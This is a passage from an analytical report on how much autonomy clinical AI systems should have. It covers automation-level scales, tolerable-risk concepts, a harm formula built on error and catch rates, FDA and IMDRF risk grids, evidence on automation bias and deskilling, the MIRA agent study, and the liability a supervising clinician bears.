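| Acting | None | None: a clinician sets the pump | High: changes the dose itself |

Festor and colleagues' scale would put both the alert and the adviser at level 1, because clinicians still decide on the treatment and carry it out. The four ratings show that the adviser does much more of the deciding, but they depend on how the levels are defined. *Algorithms in the court*, a study of automation in judicial decisions, rates a computer as low on analysis if it makes a prediction and leaves a person to interpret it. By that definition, an alert that displayed only a risk score would drop to low on analysis.

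Separate ratings also help a hospital identify where its difficulty lies. According to Habli and colleagues, existing systems without AI already identify many deteriorating patients, but this does not always lead to more treatment. If the delay comes after the alert, better analysis may save nobody, and automating the call to a senior doctor could be more useful. On emergency phone lines, call handlers miss more than a quarter of cardiac arrests. Software that recognises these calls may score well on past data, but it has not been shown to improve results in practice. Habli and colleagues also propose using AI to clean up poor audio and unclear speech, which would automate part of the information gathering and leave the judgement to the call handler.

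Still, the stages make clinical work look more orderly than it is. A doctor who suspects sepsis may start antibiotics before the tests come back, and the patient's response then becomes evidence about the diagnosis. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex industrial systems, accept that models based on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in such settings. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the model he helped create and argues that simplifying some parts and elaborating others can answer some doubts about its use in design.

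### A common language, with repairs

Much of this criticism concerns levels as a plan for building machines, but SAE offers its scale as a taxonomy to "facilitate clear communications" that "imposes no requirements". Sheridan has likewise said that he never meant his levels to prescribe design. A regulator drafting a rule or a hospital comparing products needs a short vocabulary, and four ratings for every function would be cumbersome. This is a good reason to have a single agreed scale, which medicine lacks. However, Sheridan has also cited the US driving levels as an example of levels that do not suit their context.

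A level is more informative when the developer also states the task, operating domain and fallback. A buyer learns little from "Level 5 infusion pump". A better description would say that the pump adjusts insulin for adults in intensive care who have continuous glucose measurement, stays within limits set by the prescriber, and calls the bedside nurse when it predicts a loss of control. From this, the buyer can tell where the pump should not run and who has to be nearby. The developer should also state separately who chose the goal and how much the output is likely to sway a clinician who makes the final decision.

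Wu and colleagues propose a fuller scheme for clinical robots, with four linked dimensions: what the robot can sense, plan or carry out; what the AI can recommend, prioritise or explain; how far the work can proceed without continuous human input; and who sets the goals, approves risky actions, can override the system and is responsible for the result. One of their examples is a robot that scans the thyroid gland. Its scanning is "fully autonomous", but staff supervise for safety and clinicians interpret the findings, so a single label would omit either the robot's autonomy or the human role.

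The review still uses four levels of automation (low, assistant, task-based and high) and assigns them to individual tasks. It sets no universal thresholds for moving between levels, because the acceptable delay, force or rate of diagnostic disagreement differs between imaging, rehabilitation, surgery and outpatient care.

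## What makes a degree of autonomy tolerable

A hospital deciding how much autonomy to allow a system has to know how much harm the system could cause and what care patients would get without it. Safety engineers, who have faced similar decisions about power stations and chemical plants, call a risk tolerable when people accept it in return for a benefit, on condition that someone keeps it low and monitors it.

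### Tolerable, acceptable, safe and trusted

The idea owes much to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator of workplace risks. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which deals with sites where a major chemical accident could happen, a 1992 HSE document on nuclear power stations sorted risks into three regions: unacceptable at the top, broadly acceptable at the bottom, and tolerable in between. Risks in the middle region are tolerable only if they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that this means weighing a risk against the trouble of controlling it. Suppose an ambient scribe sometimes confuses two drug names, and a cheap automatic check would catch most of the mix-ups. A hospital that left out the check would fail this test even if the mix-ups were rare.

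A tolerable risk therefore differs from an acceptable one. According to one definition in Law Insider's *tolerable definition*, a collection of wordings from legal documents, tolerating a risk "does not mean that it is regarded as negligible". People have to keep a tolerable risk under review and reduce it further when they can, whereas they can stop thinking about a negligible one. However, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on how to write safety standards, treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms (Billarand, 2022). Electropedia's *tolerable risk* (2013), which is based on an earlier edition of that guide, defines the term as risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". By that definition, a complication rate that patients accepted in 1970 could be intolerable today.

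In the same guide, "safe" means free of intolerable risk, so a safe device can still injure someone. Trust, however, is an attitude of the people who use a system. Clinicians with automation bias trust a system more than its record justifies, and others may distrust a system that works well. A survey in which doctors say they trust a dosing program therefore doesn't show how many patients it would harm.

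HSE does not apply one limit to every industry. It explains that hazards differ and people may accept some more readily than others, but regulators always need to know how the risks compare. As a rough upper limit, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* suggests a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk for the benefit of society. These are yearly risks to one person, so they do not translate directly into a limit for a single scan or operation.

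### From an error to a harm

For a clinical system, a simple formula gives the residual harm, meaning the harm to expect from errors that nobody catches:

expected serious harms = uses × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × chance that an uncaught error does serious harm

The error rate is the share of uses in which the output is wrong, so it depends on what counts as an error. If a count of errors in clinical notes includes spelling mistakes, the error rate will be much higher and the chance that any one error does harm will be much lower. Two hospitals could therefore report very different error rates for equally dangerous software.

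The catch rate is the share of errors that someone notices and corrects before they do harm. It depends partly on whether anyone checks the output, and partly on whether that person can recognise a mistake. A hospital has to measure it, because requiring a clinician to check every output does not show that the clinician catches the errors.

People can catch fewer of a system's errors when they have less time to intervene. If an AI scribe writes the wrong dose in a note, the doctor may notice when signing it, the pharmacist when filling the prescription, or the patient when reading the label. A robot that is about to cut an artery may leave the surgeon less than a second to stop it. An on-call doctor who needs five minutes to arrive cannot prevent an injury that a wrong infusion rate causes within two minutes.

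Extra time can also do harm. In a stroke caused by a clot, brain tissue dies while the patient waits for treatment, so a system that pauses for a doctor's approval may prevent some wrong treatments but delay treatment for many patients who need it.

The last term in the formula depends on severity and reversibility. A doctor can replace an ineffective antibiotic after a day or two, often with little lasting damage, but nobody can undo a brain haemorrhage caused by a clot-dissolving drug. Reversibility reduces harm even when nobody catches the error before the first wrong action. But the formula counts a death and a permanent nerve injury equally, as one serious harm each, so a hospital would have to weigh different kinds of harm separately.

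### Ten harms in a million, or in ten thousand

The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any real product. They compare software that writes clinical notes with a robot that performs part of an operation.

| | Notes | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Errors | 20,000 | 50 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 50% |
| Uncaught errors | 10,000 | 25 |
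| Chance that an uncaught error does serious harm | 1 in 1,000 | 40% |
| Expected serious harms | 10 | 10 |
| Risk of serious harm per use | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The note software makes 400 times as many errors as the robot, but an uncaught error by the robot is 400 times as likely to do serious harm, so the expected total of serious harm is the same for both. A health ministry that pays for both might consider the two problems equal. But a patient about to have the operation faces 100 times as much risk as a patient whose doctor is using the note software.

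Risk per use matters most to a patient deciding whether to go ahead, while total expected harm shows how much a regulator could gain by improving the software. If the note software spread to ten million consultations, the expected harms would rise to 100 without any change in the risk to each patient. According to Billarand's slides, the US Environmental Protection Agency sets different targets for individual risk from cancer-causing chemicals because it takes account of how many people each chemical reaches. By the same logic, a fault that is tolerable in a pilot at one clinic may be worth fixing before a national launch.

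The formula also shows what a hospital gives up when it makes an assistive system autonomous. Suppose it stops reviewing the notes and nobody else catches the errors. The catch rate falls from 50% to zero and the expected harms double to 20. To return to 10, the developer would have to halve the error rate to 1%. If clinicians had been catching 90% of the errors, the developer would have to cut the error rate to a tenth of its old value. Other things being equal, an unreviewed system is as safe as a reviewed one only if

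new error rate ≤ old error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Good supervision is therefore hard to replace. If the supervising clinicians catch almost nothing, removing them reduces safety only slightly, and a hospital that relies on their signatures has less protection than it appears to. A small decline in a high catch rate also matters more than it seems to, because a drop from 95% to 90% doubles the share of errors that get through, from 5% to 10%.

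Review also takes clinicians' time, about 33,000 hours if they spend two minutes checking each of the million notes. They might prevent more than ten serious harms by spending that time with patients instead, but the hospital would need evidence that they would use it that way. In the surgical example, dropping supervision would add ten serious harms among only 10,000 patients, so the benefit to each patient would have to be much larger to justify it.

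The expected number of harms doesn't show how they are spread. A tired surgeon's mistake affects one patient, whereas a faulty software update can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that installs it. Ten harms in one week are more alarming than ten over a year, although they may be easier to trace to a cause. A hospital that performs 100 of the operations a year would expect about one serious harm a decade, as would a clinic that produces 10,000 notes a year. Either could go years without an incident and wrongly conclude that its system causes no harm.

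Reviewers may also catch dangerous errors less often than trivial ones. Suppose that 20 of the 20,000 errors in the notes are dangerous. If reviewers catch half of all the errors but only five of the dangerous ones, 15 patients come to serious harm, rather than the 10 who would if reviewers caught half of the dangerous errors too. The overall catch rate alone would not show this difference. The last term in the formula should therefore come from the errors that reviewers missed, since these may be more dangerous than the average error.

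### What would happen without the system

Ten serious harms in 10,000 operations with a surgical robot could be a reason to use it or to ban it, depending on how often surgeons seriously harm patients in the same procedure without it. If they harm 1 in 500 patients, or 20 in 10,000, the robot would halve the number of harms. If they harm only 1 in 2,000, or 5 in 10,000, the robot would double it.

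A fair comparison requires similar patients. If surgeons give the robot the easy cases and keep the hard ones, the robot will look safer than it is. The comparison should also count errors the same way for surgeons and robots. Nurses and anaesthetists catch some of a surgeon's errors, so comparing the surgeon's uncaught errors with all of the robot's errors would favour the surgeon.

Even after a fair comparison, people can disagree about how much better than a clinician the machine must be. Some arguments for a stricter standard are that a software fault can spread widely, and that the machine may harm patients whom a surgeon would have treated safely, even if it harms fewer in total. But waiting for near perfection also harms patients. In the first surgical example, 20 patients in 10,000 would be seriously harmed in each year of delay, when the robot could have reduced that to 10.

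Some patients would otherwise see no clinician. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that 300 in a group of 10,000 people with diabetes have treatable eye disease.

| | Cases found | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody examines them | 0 | 300 |
| A system that detects 85% of cases | 255 | 45 |
| Specialists who detect 95% of cases | 285 | 15 |

The system finds 255 more people who need treatment than would be found with no examination, but it misses 30 more than specialists would. An accuracy of 85% may therefore be tolerable in a district without eye specialists but not in a city that has them.

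Finding the disease is only useful if someone can treat it. If the system wrongly flags 10% of the 9,700 people without eye disease, it will refer 970 of them along with 255 who have it. A district with few specialists may be unable to see all 1,225 people, and the false alarms could delay treatment for those who need it.

People can also use a comparison with no care to excuse poor care indefinitely. IUPAC's toxicology definition of *tolerable risk* covers a risk that people can tolerate "for the time being", given its benefits and assuming that proper controls minimise it. If the district hires an eye specialist, the system's 45 missed cases may no longer be tolerable, even though the software has not changed.

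### The international regulators' grid

Regulators often have to judge software before anyone has measured how often it errs in ordinary use and how often those errors are caught. One solution is to sort software by its purpose. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published a grid that classifies medical device software by how important its information is to the care decision and how serious the patient's condition is. The categories run from I, with the least potential effect on patients, to IV, with the greatest.

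| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Software "drives" management when it guides the next step, for example by identifying early signs of a disease. It "informs" management when it offers information or options that do not trigger prompt action. Software that diagnoses strokes would be in category IV, while software that only gathers background information about stroke patients would be in category II.

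The grid measures how important the output is, but not whether anyone can stop it. Two programs that diagnose the same disease are in the same category even if a specialist reviews every result from one and nobody reviews the other's. The AMA raised this problem in a letter to the FDA about one of the agency's earlier papers. According to the AMA's *FDA must guard against bias in AI, focus on patient outcomes*, the grid ignored whether humans had any chance to intervene in a fully autonomous system.

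In 2025 IMDRF followed the grid with *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk*. It focuses on accurately describing a program and its intended use, and on using that description to identify how the software could cause harm.

### The FDA's two axes

In August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on AI that produces open-ended text or other content. The paper gives independence its own axis in what FDA's press release calls a "possible two-axis framework". FDA states on its web page that the paper is for discussion only and is neither draft nor final guidance. It also leaves open whether the ideas would fit its existing legal powers.

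The horizontal axis describes what a function does and how independently. It has four steps, as Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's summary, sets out:

1. The function gives information without directing anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
2. It gives information that directs action, such as telling someone to seek emergency care.
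3. It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It takes action autonomously.

The vertical axis measures the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Risk rises towards the upper right. Innolitics also reports where several of FDA's examples fall.

| Example | What the function does | Consequence of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Advises | Lower |
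| Whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain | Advises | Higher |
| How to adjust basal insulin | Advises | Higher |
| Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts autonomously | Lower |
| Starting a set of clot-dissolving treatment orders for a stroke | Acts autonomously | Higher |

The medical reasons concern how much harm a mistake can do. A poison ivy rash usually heals without treatment, but chest pain may be a heart attack, and someone who stays home on bad advice could die. Basal insulin, the long-acting dose that controls blood sugar between meals and overnight, can lower it dangerously if a patient takes too much. An unnecessary antibiotic can cause side effects or an allergic reaction, but a clot-dissolving drug given for a stroke caused by bleeding can kill.

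The law firm WSGR points out in its summary that a function can take action without being in the highest-risk group. A program that prescribes for strep throat without a doctor acts more independently than one that advises on chest pain, but its mistakes will usually be less serious.

Advice can also be autonomous. A chatbot that tells a patient to raise their insulin dose is autonomous if the patient simply does so, but assistive if it gives the same advice to a doctor. On FDA's horizontal axis, the output would count as information that directs action in both cases, so the grid also has to account for who receives it.

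### What moves a function on the grid

According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk because patients may be less able to judge an answer. The agency raises a similar question about generalists who use software designed around specialist knowledge. In the harm formula, these users may have a lower catch rate. WSGR describes a related case, software that measures something or processes a signal. Its output doesn't direct anyone to act, but it can still be dangerous if the user has no independent way to check it.

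The boundary between informing and directing is gradual. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that advice can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A chatbot might also become more directive during a conversation, first explaining how blood pressure tablets work and, ten messages later, telling the patient to skip tonight's dose. Testing only the first answer would miss that dangerous instruction. Innolitics reports that FDA would assess such a system on the realistic course of a conversation.

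When software decides how urgently someone needs care, FDA also considers the harm from both overestimating and underestimating the urgency. A chatbot that sent every patient with chest pain to hospital would miss no heart attacks among them, but according to Hall Render it could cause unnecessary care, anxiety and strain on resources. Patients might also stop believing the warnings.

The two axes cover only part of the harm formula. The vertical axis reflects how bad an uncaught error would be, and less supervision on the horizontal axis generally means a lower catch rate. Neither axis includes the number of uses or the error rate, which FDA would examine through separate tests of competence. A system that is wrong once in 10,000 uses can therefore have the same position on the grid as one that is wrong once in ten. The grid also omits the alternative to using the software, although WSGR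 reports that FDA asks whether to compare some devices with unaided judgement, a delayed specialist review or no intervention.

### Responses to the grid

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA's grid does not show whether a function is a medical device, how much scrutiny FDA would apply in each region, or how the regions relate to its existing classes of low, moderate and high risk. A developer can therefore use the grid to estimate where its product belongs, but not to learn what evidence FDA would want.

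FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Some addressed issues outside the grid. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare provider groups want FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports the two axes but finds them too vague to apply consistently. It agrees that a disclaimer does not make advice less directive, and asks FDA for positive criteria and worked examples from different areas of medicine. Without these, two manufacturers could place similar products differently, and FDA's reviewers would have no common standard for judging between them. The criticism is fair, and the chatbot that drifts into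 giving instructions shows why a few simple examples won't be enough.

The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier merely because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. A clinician may catch the first tool's mistakes before the patient acts on them, but the patient may be the only check on the second. The Chamber's members would benefit from lighter rules, but the distinction is sound. It is also compatible with FDA's concern, because nobody qualified reviews the output when a patient acts alone on advice about insulin.

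The Chamber also worries that if a small change in wording moved a product into a category with far heavier requirements, companies might design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. A developer could, for example, replace "take two more units" with "people with your readings often take two more units", and the patient would probably inject the same dose. The Chamber wants requirements to increase gradually with risk and to take account of safeguards. That would fit the way harm varies, but developers would have to estimate how often errors occur and how often they are caught, which many have not yet measured.

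## What a supervising clinician adds, and who answers for errors

In most automation scales for clinical AI, the safeguard is a supervising clinician. How much protection that clinician gives depends on the share of the AI's errors they catch. Researchers can estimate this share by deliberately showing clinicians wrong advice and counting how often they reject it.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. A clinician may act on a wrong suggestion or overlook a tumour because the software did not mark it.

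*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

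| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is close to a catch rate. It is slightly too low because a radiologist who rejected the suggestion but then chose another wrong category is counted as having failed. By the harm formula, a system that made a fifth fewer errors would be as safe without review as the current one is with review by inexperienced readers. To match review by very experienced readers, it would have to make about 46% fewer errors.

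These percentages may not carry over to a hospital. The AI product did not exist, no patient's care depended on the answers, and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, which is probably more than a hospital would accept from a real product. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading.

In another simulated study, with 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice pushed diagnostic accuracy significantly below baseline, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. The review reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, but this figure probably refers to odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts very low. According to the review, trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and people defer more when an output is hard to check. A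 doctor can compare an AI-written note with a conversation that has just ended, but has no such check on a risk score. Explanations of the AI's reasoning do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.

Researchers do not always find automation bias when they look for it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which a chatbot called PreA prepared information for the specialist. If doctors had simply adopted PreA's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors without the chatbot, but a classifier trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance. This suggests that the doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale. However, the trial included no planted errors, so it can't show how many the doctors would have caught.

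The timing of advice may matter too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also found a sign of overreliance when doctors received suggestions while they were still questioning the patient and forming their first ideas.

### Watching for rare errors

Automation bias affects people even when they are paying attention, and supervisors' attention also lapses. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and to report occasional double steps. They missed more of these after the first half hour.

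Rare errors are harder to spot than common ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for a target object. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

A more accurate system therefore gives its supervisor a harder job. Suppose a system is wrong in 2% of cases and its supervisor catches 60% of the errors. In 10,000 cases, the supervisor catches 120 errors and misses 80. The developer then cuts the error rate to 0.1%, and the supervisor, who now sees errors much less often, catches only 30% of them. Patients are much safer because only seven errors get through. But the supervisor now reviews 10,000 cases to catch three errors, and a hospital might reasonably ask whether that is the best use of a doctor's time.

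Hospitals can counter the loss of attention by mixing known errors into the work, as airport security does with fake images of weapons. This also gives them a running estimate of how often clinicians catch errors. It takes time, and the hospital must make sure that no planted error reaches a patient.

### Taking over cold

An on-call clinician who takes over at level 3, on either the driving scale or Festor and colleagues' clinical scale, starts with no knowledge of the case.

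A pump that controls a sepsis patient's blood pressure might call a doctor when the pressure keeps falling despite higher doses. If the doctor needs four minutes to reach the bed and six to work out what has happened, the patient must survive for ten minutes on the last dose or a simple backup rule. A developer who counted only the time to reach the bed would underestimate the delay by more than half.

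The system also hands over the cases it cannot manage, which tend to be the difficult ones. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating the easy part of a job leaves the operator with the hard part and less practice at it. Automation bias can also persist after the handover. If the pump's display shows six hours of treatment for sepsis, the doctor may be slow to consider that the patient is bleeding internally.

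Doctors have long supervised other doctors on call. In German emergency departments, for example, junior doctors manage patients first while board-certified physicians supervise on call (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026, *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*). The junior doctor has examined the patient and can answer questions about what seemed odd, and the senior doctor usually knows how far to trust that particular junior. A hospital that replaces the junior doctor with software has to find other ways to tell the supervisor what seemed odd about the patient and how far to trust the software.

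### Whether supervisors lose their skill

A catch rate measured this year may not hold in five years if clinicians lose skills they no longer practise. Researchers call this deskilling and have studied it most closely in colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor inspects the bowel. The software is assistive because the doctor decides what to remove.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI before and after the centres introduced it for other examinations. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?* also discusses this result. The study was retrospective and had no comparison group of centres without AI, so changes in patient mix or workload could explain part of the fall.

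A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

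| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the software helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using the software than before.

The trial was small enough to miss a modest decline. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI phase were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The decline in the Polish study corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside that interval, although the two studies counted different types of growth. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The whole inexperienced group was also gaining experience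 throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

AI may also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with detection software later performed better colonoscopies on their own than those who had trained conventionally. They studied only six doctors, too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in talent.

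Deskilling is therefore a real possibility but not an established result of using AI. Its consequences would be worst where a hospital relies on the same doctors both to catch the system's errors and to take over when it breaks down.

### The argument for leaving the doctor out

If supervisors miss many errors, a hospital could try to supervise better or stop supervising. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA, argues that AI alone is likely to give better care than doctors with or without AI. The claim covers cognitive work such as diagnosis, not surgery. It contradicts Robert Wachter's book *A Giant Leap*, which puts doctors aided by AI in the top tier and calls AI-only care medicine's "economy class".

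The argument's premise is that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Recent results support much of this. Ferber and colleagues report that Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system of several AI agents, improved diagnostic accuracy on complex written cases.

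Ferber and colleagues tested their agent, MIRA, in a simulated hospital record system, where it questioned a simulated patient by chat, ordered and interpreted tests, diagnosed the patient, prescribed drugs, requested operations and decided on admission. On 311 emergency cases reconstructed from real records, MIRA diagnosed 87.8% correctly. Four board-certified physicians scored 78.1% under the same conditions, and a group of six doctors, four of them residents, scored 71.1%. MIRA also requested 53.5% of the procedures that the real patients had received, compared with 38.3% for the board-certified physicians, and followed treatment guidelines more often. A physician who checked its orders for 56 patients found no dangerous drug interactions or conflicts with allergies, but 3% of its 468 prescriptions gave the wrong route, such as a tablet instead of an injection.

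The JAMA viewpoint then predicts that the gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors lose skills. The evidence on doctors' skills is mixed, but the improvement in AI is easier to see. An earlier study by Hager and colleagues, which used records from the same database as MIRA's, concluded that the language models of the time were too unreliable to manage complex cases alone.

The conclusion depends most on a further premise, that an AI which consistently beats doctors working alone will also beat doctors who are working with it. This sounds odd, since a doctor could simply accept everything the AI proposes and do equally well. In practice doctors overrule correct answers too. Supervision improves accuracy only if

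error rate × catch rate > (1 − error rate) × wrongful override rate

where the wrongful override rate is the share of the system's correct outputs that the supervisor replaces with wrong ones. MIRA was wrong in 12.2% of cases. A supervisor who caught half of those errors would raise its accuracy by 6.1 percentage points, and would cancel the gain by spoiling about 7% of its correct diagnoses. If the system were wrong in only 1% of cases, spoiling about 0.5% would be enough.

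The mammogram experiment suggests that wrongful overrides are common. When the suggestion was right, the very experienced radiologists still gave a wrong rating 17.7% of the time. When it was wrong, they caught the error 45.5% of the time. At these rates, they would improve on a system only if it was wrong in more than about 28% of cases. Choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories is partly a matter of judgement, so some of the wrong ratings may have been harmless.

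A randomised trial from 2024 found a similar pattern with a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, either with the model and their usual resources or with their usual resources alone. The median diagnostic reasoning scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it.

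Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) also found, across 106 experiments, most of them outside medicine, that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding a person tended to reduce performance when the AI was better alone, but adding AI tended to help when people were better alone.

These averages describe only the forms of collaboration that researchers tested, and some forms do better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial of GPT-4 that found a modest improvement on patient care tasks, and other recent work that suggests larger benefits when doctors receive training in AI or follow a workflow built for collaboration. A hospital could also limit what supervisors may change. If they could veto a dangerous order but not rewrite a diagnosis, they would have fewer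 chances to overrule a correct answer.

The inequality also gives every error equal weight. A supervisor who delays ten harmless prescriptions and stops one fatal dose lowers the system's accuracy but may well save a life. The premise is therefore plausible for average diagnostic accuracy but much less certain for serious harm, which few of these studies measured. The physicians compared with MIRA worked without it, so that comparison does not test supervision.

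### The reply: teammates, not doctors

*Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from a radiology laboratory at Northwestern University, argues that medicine needs "AI teammates, not AI doctors". AI would handle data synthesis, pattern recognition and paperwork, while clinicians would contribute context, ethical judgement and accountability. The commentary's main evidence is the gap between test conditions and clinical practice. Google's conversational system AMIE beat primary care doctors on 30 of 32 criteria, but the test used text conversations without real patients or clinical responsibility.

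Some of the commentary's supporting evidence is weaker. In a Stanford study, a system built from the best AI agent for each part of a diagnosis was right 67.7% of the time, against 77.4% for a system whose parts were individually worse but worked better together. This supports testing whole systems, but the study compared one AI system with another, so it doesn't show what adding a doctor would do. The commentary also cites research in which experts abandoned correct judgements because an AI disagreed. That finding counts against teamwork between doctors and AI, so the JAMA viewpoint could cite it too. The complaint that AMIE cannot order tests or prescribe became less relevant two months later, when MIRA did both in simulation.

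The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. *Beyond autonomy* accepts autonomy for low-risk, high-volume sorting, such as reporting normal chest X-rays, but opposes it for complex diagnosis and treatment. The JAMA viewpoint supports autonomous AI for those complex tasks. The main evidence for this comes from simulated cases, so the argument depends heavily on how well they represent real patients.

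### What simulated cases leave out

MIRA's simulated patient gave consistent answers to rephrased questions 99.4% of the time. Real patients forget their tablets, contradict themselves and leave out what embarrasses them. Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated patient may be more structured than a real one, but note that the physicians questioned the same simulation. That makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how well MIRA or the physicians would do with real patients who are frightened and in pain.

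Every patient in the diagnostic comparison had one of eight conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pancreatic cancer. People also come to emergency departments with rare diseases, several problems at once, or nothing seriously wrong. MIRA did less well on less clear-cut conditions. In the full set of 574 cases, it identified 98.6% of appendicitis cases but only 72.4% of pneumonia cases.

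Scoring relied on one hospital's records, so a physician who chose a different but reasonable procedure lost marks. The physicians ordered 28.3% of the blood tests in the record, while MIRA ordered 51.1%. Some of that gap may have arisen because the physicians were using an unfamiliar interface and had to request tests that a hospital would run routinely. The database is available to registered researchers, so some cases could have been in the training data of the language model behind MIRA. Ferber and colleagues consider this unlikely but suggest treating the results as a possible upper bound.

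Mistakes in a simulation harm no patients. In a separate test of admission decisions, MIRA admitted everyone who needed a bed, but also 6 of 20 patients with a blood clot in the lungs who could have gone home. In a full hospital, those six admissions would have taken beds from other patients.

The effect of changing the patient's sex deserves a larger test. Accuracy fell by 10 percentage points across 80 cases when the researchers made this change. The fall was no longer significant after they corrected for testing six changes, and they describe the agent as stable. But the confidence interval ran from 2.5 to 17.5 points, so the test could not exclude a large effect.

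None of this shows that physicians would outperform the agent in a real hospital, since real conditions also make physicians' work harder. Alfonso Valencia, a computational biologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), calls MIRA a research development, not a system that hospitals use. A trial with real patients would need a third group, in which physicians supervise the agent, to show what supervision adds.

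### Who is liable at each level

Although MIRA outscored the physicians, the study's senior author, Jakob Kather, compares AI agents to an aircraft's autopilot and says that "ultimate responsibility will always remain with the physicians" (TU Dresden, *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records*, 2026).

Bitterman and colleagues, who proposed one of the five-level scales, would divide liability by level. They hold the clinician liable for errors with an assistive system, because the clinician makes the final decision. For autonomous systems, they cite the AMA's recommendation that developers be liable. At their level 3, where a clinician is the backup, liability would depend on whether the AI caused the error directly or the clinician caused it after stepping in. This is a proposal, and the actual law varies between countries.

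The rule gives clear answers in simple cases and runs into trouble when the causes mix, as these hypothetical cases of drug dosing show.

| What happened | Who is liable under the rule |
|---|---|
| A program suggests a wrong dose and a doctor accepts it | Doctor |
| A pump gives a wrong dose without calling anyone | Developer |
| A pump calls a doctor in time, and the doctor sets a wrong dose | Doctor |
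| A pump calls too late or with a misleading summary, and the doctor's correction fails | Unclear |

The last case is the handover problem again. The doctor made the final mistake, but the system set the conditions for it.

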